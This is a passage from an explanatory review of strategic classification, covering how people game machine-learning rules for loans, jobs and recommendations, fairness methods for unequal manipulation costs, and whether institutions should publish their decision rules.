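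An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives detailed estimates. When paid an extra US cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People who said they had advanced technical skills found gaming about 10% easier than others did. Overall differences were much larger, and people at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th.

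In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to predict, for example, that they had a high income. For some people it used a rule from LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful features, and for others a rule trained to account for gaming. Some could see the rule and use a calculator to find out how much different behaviour would earn them, while others knew only what the app was meant to predict.

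High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the LASSO income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Given the estimated cost of changing this behaviour, that would lead an average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule, produced by the new training, deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which would lead to a drop of about three. It also used evening texts, which were harder to change, in place of incoming texts.

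Showing people the standard rules made those rules perform 23% worse. The robust rules performed only 9.3% worse when people could see them, so the new training removed 59% of the loss from disclosure. That estimate is considerably uncertain, with a standard error of 18.7 points and a plausible range of roughly 22% to 96%. In the 2020 version, the comparison of visible rules uses 252 weeks of individual behaviour under the standard rules and 216 under the robust ones.

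This experiment is strong evidence that planning for gaming can help, because real people had money at stake and the researchers assigned the rules at random. It's weaker evidence that either kind of rule worked well. Before any gaming, a dozen phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes. In the 2020 version, when people could see the rules, the typical error was $4.31 for the robust rules and $4.93 for the standard ones, while the average payment was about $3. The experiment measured accuracy but not fairness between groups.

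Few lenders could run an experiment like this for every feature they use. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones, but were too low overall. Expert opinion could help an institution decide which features are safer to use, but might lead it to overcorrect.

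### Closing the gap in costs

An accurate classifier can still be harder for one group to pass than for another. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while limiting the difference between groups in social burden, the average effort or expense of getting accepted. The institution chooses whether to measure this burden for everyone or only for qualified people.

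Equal selection rates don't close this gap. In the earlier two-group example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and raising a score by one unit costs 2.5 in Group A and 5 in Group B. A threshold of 0.5 on the original scores selects half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies all the usual fairness constraints. But rejected people are on average 0.25 below the threshold, so reaching it costs them an average of 0.625 in A and 1.25 in B. Averaged over everyone in each group, the burden is 0.31 for A and 0.63 for B.

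A gap between groups can remain even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. If a bank rejects half of each group, and rejected applicants are 5 points short on average in one group and 15 in the other, those in the second group need to gain three times as many points on average to be accepted. Selection rates don't capture this difference because they measure only the share of applicants accepted.

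Keswani and Celis checked this on American credit scores by trying every pair of thresholds for Black and white borrowers on a 100-point scale. Among pairs with nearly equal selection rates, the burden gap ranged from 30 points against Black borrowers to 12 points in their favour. The most accurate pair that met the new constraint left almost no burden gap and was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% without a constraint.

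They also used census data to predict which Californians earned over $50,000, assuming that any change was twice as hard for Black people as for white people.

| Training method | Selection rate, Black minus white | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −11 points | 2.23 |
| Equal selection rates | +1 point | 1.12 |
| Equal burdens | +24 points | 0.04 |

Equalising selection rates halved the burden gap. Closing the gap completely reduced accuracy only from 84% to 82%, but made the selection rate for Black people 24 percentage points higher than the rate for white people. An institution that has promised equal selection rates therefore can't also promise equal burdens when the groups' costs differ this much.

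The same conflict appears in the two-group example. Lowering B's threshold to 0.35 would reduce its burden to A's level, but the institution would then select 65% of B and 50% of A. Raising A's threshold to 0.71 would also close the gap, by making A's burden as high as B's. A limit on the gap allows either change, but the goal of accuracy may keep an institution from raising A's threshold, because lowering B's causes fewer mistakes in this example.

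Keswani and Celis defend equal burdens by arguing that people often respond to correct a wrong decision. They mention Black activists who reword harmless posts so that a platform won't remove them. Wrong decisions do more harm to a group that can't easily overturn them than to one that can. Keswani and Celis accept that making responses easier also makes gaming easier, but they argue that an institution's reliance on easily gamed features doesn't justify placing a heavier burden on one group than another.

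The method requires the institution to know only how steeply costs rise in each group, whereas a full model of behaviour would require knowing more about them. But an error in that estimate directly affects the result. The doubled costs in the census test were an assumption, and if the true ratio were smaller, the classifier would overcompensate. To use a different threshold for each group, the institution must also know everyone's group and be allowed to act on it.

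### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to minimise the error rate of whichever group has the highest one. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian apply this aim to the errors that remain after people respond, and let each group have its own manipulation costs. The training objective is

the smallest possible value of max(error in A after responses, error in B after responses).

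Comparing the worst group's error can decide between equally accurate thresholds. In the two-group example, any single threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 leads to the same number of mistakes. The worst group's error is lowest at 0.8, where both groups have a 10% error rate. At 0.7 or 0.9, one group's error rate is 20%.

An institution required to equalise error rates could do so by making more mistakes in the group it serves better. Minimising the error rate of the worst-served group gives it no reason to do this, since the extra mistakes would help nobody. The institution needs to know people's groups during training, but if it uses one threshold for everyone, it doesn't have to ask applicants for their group.

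The drawback is that all mistakes count equally towards an error rate, although at 0.8 the mistakes in A are all wrongful admissions and those in B are all wrongful rejections. B's members would be better off at 0.7. To protect B, an institution would have to minimise wrongful rejections instead of total errors, and accept more unqualified people from A.

A group whose outcomes are hard to predict can also dominate training. If the best possible error is 30% for one group and 5% for another, lowering the second group's error below 30% does not improve the worst error. An institution would need a second rule for choosing among classifiers with the same worst error.

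### Giving every résumé a second version

These methods all require estimates of how much effort or money it takes people to respond. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh, Hong and Shen, 2025) avoids this in hiring, where the main response is to have a language model rewrite a résumé. In its scheme, the employer runs every résumé it receives through its own language model and considers both versions.

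Suppose a qualified candidate's résumé scores 65 as she wrote it and 85 after a good language model rewrites it. An unqualified candidate's résumé scores 50 without a model and 70 with one. Some candidates in each group use a model and some don't. An employer that wants to avoid hiring any unqualified candidates must set its threshold just above 70, so it rejects qualified candidates who didn't use a model.

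If the employer rewrites every résumé and counts the higher of the two scores, those candidates rise from 65 to 85 and pass. Unqualified candidates who didn't use a model rise only to 70 and still fail. Candidates who had already used a good model gain little from a second rewrite. The threshold stays the same, and having a better writing tool no longer gives candidates an advantage.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme improves both accuracy and fairness if the employer hires as many qualified people as it can without hiring any unqualified ones. Because a language model gives a different result each time it rewrites a résumé, they also consider making more than two versions. As the number grows, the decision stops depending on which tools a candidate's group had. They tested the scheme by using language models to rewrite real résumés and running them through an open-source screening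 tool, so the test doesn't show how applicants would respond to an employer that used the scheme.

The condition about unqualified people matters. If the employer in the example were willing to make some bad hires and set its threshold at 68, it would already accept unqualified candidates who used a model. With a second version of every résumé, it would accept all the other unqualified candidates too. The scheme also can't help if rewriting raises everyone's score to near the top of the scale.

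An employer that rewrote every résumé with its own screening model might reduce one bias, though. Xu and colleagues found that such models prefer summaries they wrote themselves, and rewriting would give every candidate a version in the preferred style. The employer would have to make sure the model didn't add qualifications the candidate never claimed.

### When people copy one another

Most of these methods assume that each person responds to the rule independently. In practice, applicants often don't know the rule but know somebody who was accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* presents a training method that simulates this situation. Each simulated applicant sees some accepted people with similar features and chooses the most worthwhile profile to copy. An applicant who sees nobody suitable changes nothing.

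The classifier is trained on the copied profiles and penalized according to how often it gives similar people different decisions. Training balances this penalty against accuracy. A strict ban on such differences wouldn't work for yes-or-no decisions. If there were applicants at every score from 0 to 100, and those one point apart had to get the same decision, accepting one applicant would mean accepting all of them.

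The institution can't know exactly whom each applicant knows, so the method replaces 20% of the people applicants can see with others during training. In tests, this made accuracy more stable when applicants saw different people from those assumed in training.

The tests covered seven datasets, including credit, income and spam data, and compared this method with one designed for people who respond independently. On simulated mobile payments, when people copied one another, this method raised accuracy from 76% to 86% and cut inconsistent decisions between similar people from 10.2% to 5.1%. On credit card records, it cut inconsistent decisions from 26.8% to 22.1% even when people responded independently.

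For the ordinary classifier on the payments data, inconsistent decisions were less common when people copied one another (10.2%) than when they responded independently (14.8%). Copying moves people into areas where the classifier accepts nearly everyone, so they tend to get the same decision. A fall in inconsistency can therefore be a sign of gaming, which should worry anyone who monitors this kind of fairness.

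The paper's main weakness is its assumption about who can see whose information. Loan applicants rarely see a successful applicant's full financial record. The paper also covers cases where people see only a few features or hear about successes by chance, but it has no data on which case is realistic. If members of one group know more accepted people than members of another, copying would favour the better-connected group, and a penalty on differences between similar people wouldn't necessarily correct this.

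### Should the institution publish its rule?

Copying is one way people can learn about a rule that an institution keeps secret. Institutions usually justify secrecy as a defence against gaming, and the Kenyan experiment gives that argument some support. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes could have been due to chance. Once people could see the standard rules, those rules became much less accurate.

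Secrecy works less well when only some people know the rule. Suppose two groups have the same scores and costs, people who start at 0.5 or above are qualified, and everyone can raise their score by 0.4. Friends and relatives have told 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B what the threshold is, and the rest don't respond.

| Rule | Qualified people accepted (A / B) | Unqualified people accepted (A / B) |
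|---|---|---|
| Secret threshold of 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 48% / 16% |
| Secret threshold of 0.9 | 68% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| Published threshold of 0.9 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

With the lower secret threshold, unqualified people with inside knowledge get in, mostly from A. With the higher one, the institution keeps them out but also rejects qualified people, mostly from B, who didn't know they had to raise their scores. Publishing the higher threshold removes both gaps, but qualified people then lose an average of 0.4 times the value of acceptance by raising their scores. If nobody knew the secret, a threshold of 0.5 would be best for everyone who is qualified.

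Another argument rests on people's right to reasons. Someone whom a bank rejects without explanation can't tell whether the bank made a mistake or what to improve. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Such an explanation needn't include every weight in a model, but a useful one will reveal something people can act on.

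In the compromise that Lv and colleagues tested, applicants see only a list of possible constraints. As simulated applicants worked out which constraint applied, the institution accepted more of the qualified ones. When applicants learned fast, the paper's measure of qualified acceptances rose from 0.561 in the fifth round to 0.597 in the fortieth. Not knowing the constraint had therefore kept some qualified applicants from being accepted.

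The case against full secrecy is less secure than the proofs suggest. In the model, the true threshold is higher for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group, and people who don't know that the thresholds differ aim for a common one in between. Suppose the true thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6, and everyone aims for 0.7. Members of the advantaged group who stop at 0.7 are rejected, while members of the disadvantaged group are accepted after doing more than they needed to. The appendix instead assigns the wrongful rejections to the disadvantaged group, which doesn't follow from these thresholds.

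The proof that secrecy demands more effort from both groups has a similar problem. It assumes that people first aim for the common threshold and then adjust again when they discover the true one. But if every point takes the same effort to gain, going from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.8 takes no more effort than going straight to 0.8. In that case, only the disadvantaged group wastes any effort. Secrecy could still be a bad policy, but it would harm the two groups differently.

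The Kenyan results suggest that whether an institution needs to keep its rule secret depends partly on how it trains the rule. A rule trained on old records may lose much of its accuracy once published, which makes secrecy look necessary. A rule trained with disclosure in mind loses less, and it also leaves the institution better prepared for a leak. This favours disclosure for loans and jobs, where most people who respond to the rule may be qualified. The case is weaker for a fraud filter, because a bank gains nothing from teaching fraudsters how to pass it, but honest customers it blocks still need a reason and a way to object.

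### When users act together to make a model fairer

People outside an institution can also change a classifier that learns from their data by changing how they respond to it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes strategies for users who want a music service to recommend emerging artists more fairly but can't change its model directly. The users coordinate their behaviour so that the service learns to make different recommendations.

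A small group can have a large effect when a system is near a tipping point. Suppose a job site shows women engineering advertisements only if at least 5% of the women who see them click, and the current rate is 4%. If 2% of the women agree to click on every advertisement, the rate rises to 5.9%, and the site starts showing the advertisements to all women without anyone there changing the rule.

This remedy is unreliable, as the same example shows. The women who click do unpaid work to correct the site's bias, and they have to guess how it learns. If they stop, the rate may fall below 5% again. The site also can't learn from the extra clicks which women want engineering jobs, so it may show the advertisements to many who don't.

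Coordinated clicking is also hard to distinguish from attackers' false reports and poisoned records, because the techniques are similar and a platform can't tell from the data what their purpose is. A defence that discards unusual records could remove those of a small group seeking fair treatment along with those of attackers. Users could explain publicly what they are doing and why, but this would make it easier for the platform to ignore their data.

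### What the methods assume

The methods designed for institutions need different information, and their tests put different demands on them.

| Method | What it must know about costs | Whether it uses people's groups | Who responded in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on predicted responses | How much each behaviour changes for a given reward | No | Paid participants in Kenya |
| Equal burdens | How steeply costs rise in each group | Yes, to set separate thresholds | Nobody; the researchers assumed the costs |
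| Lowest worst-group error | Each group's costs | Yes, in training | Simulated people |
| Two versions of each résumé | Nothing | No | Language models that rewrote real résumés |
| Training on imitation | Costs, and whom people can see | No | Simulated people |
| A list of possible constraints | Costs | Yes, to apply the constraint | Simulated people |

Only the first method has been tested on people who knew a classifier was judging them and could earn money by changing its decision. It is also the only one in the table that isn't designed to make outcomes fairer. The fairness methods were all tested on real records or documents, but a record of someone's income or credit score doesn't show what that person would have done under a different rule.

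Most of the simulations assume that people find their best response, but Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people misjudge which features matter. Applicants in the imitation model avoid this problem only by copying someone else. Lv and colleagues' applicants don't know the constraint at first, but they revise their beliefs by a fixed formula and then choose the best response to those beliefs. Real applicants may instead give up after one rejection or follow bad advice for years.

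The Kenyan method depends less on people reasoning perfectly, because it uses what people did to estimate how hard their behaviour is to change. Someone who ignores an offer because they don't understand it looks the same in the data as someone who finds the behaviour hard to change. This helps predict behaviour, since the institution only needs to know how much people will respond, not why.

When one group responds less than another, the fair remedy depends on why. Suppose an institution pays members of two groups to change a feature, and Group B responds half as much as Group A. If the change takes B's members twice as much money or effort, a lower threshold for B or help with the change would reduce their burden. If they didn't understand the offer, a clear explanation might be enough, and a lower threshold would compensate them for a difficulty they don't have. An experiment could distinguish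 these explanations by carefully explaining the rule to a random half of each group before offering the payments.
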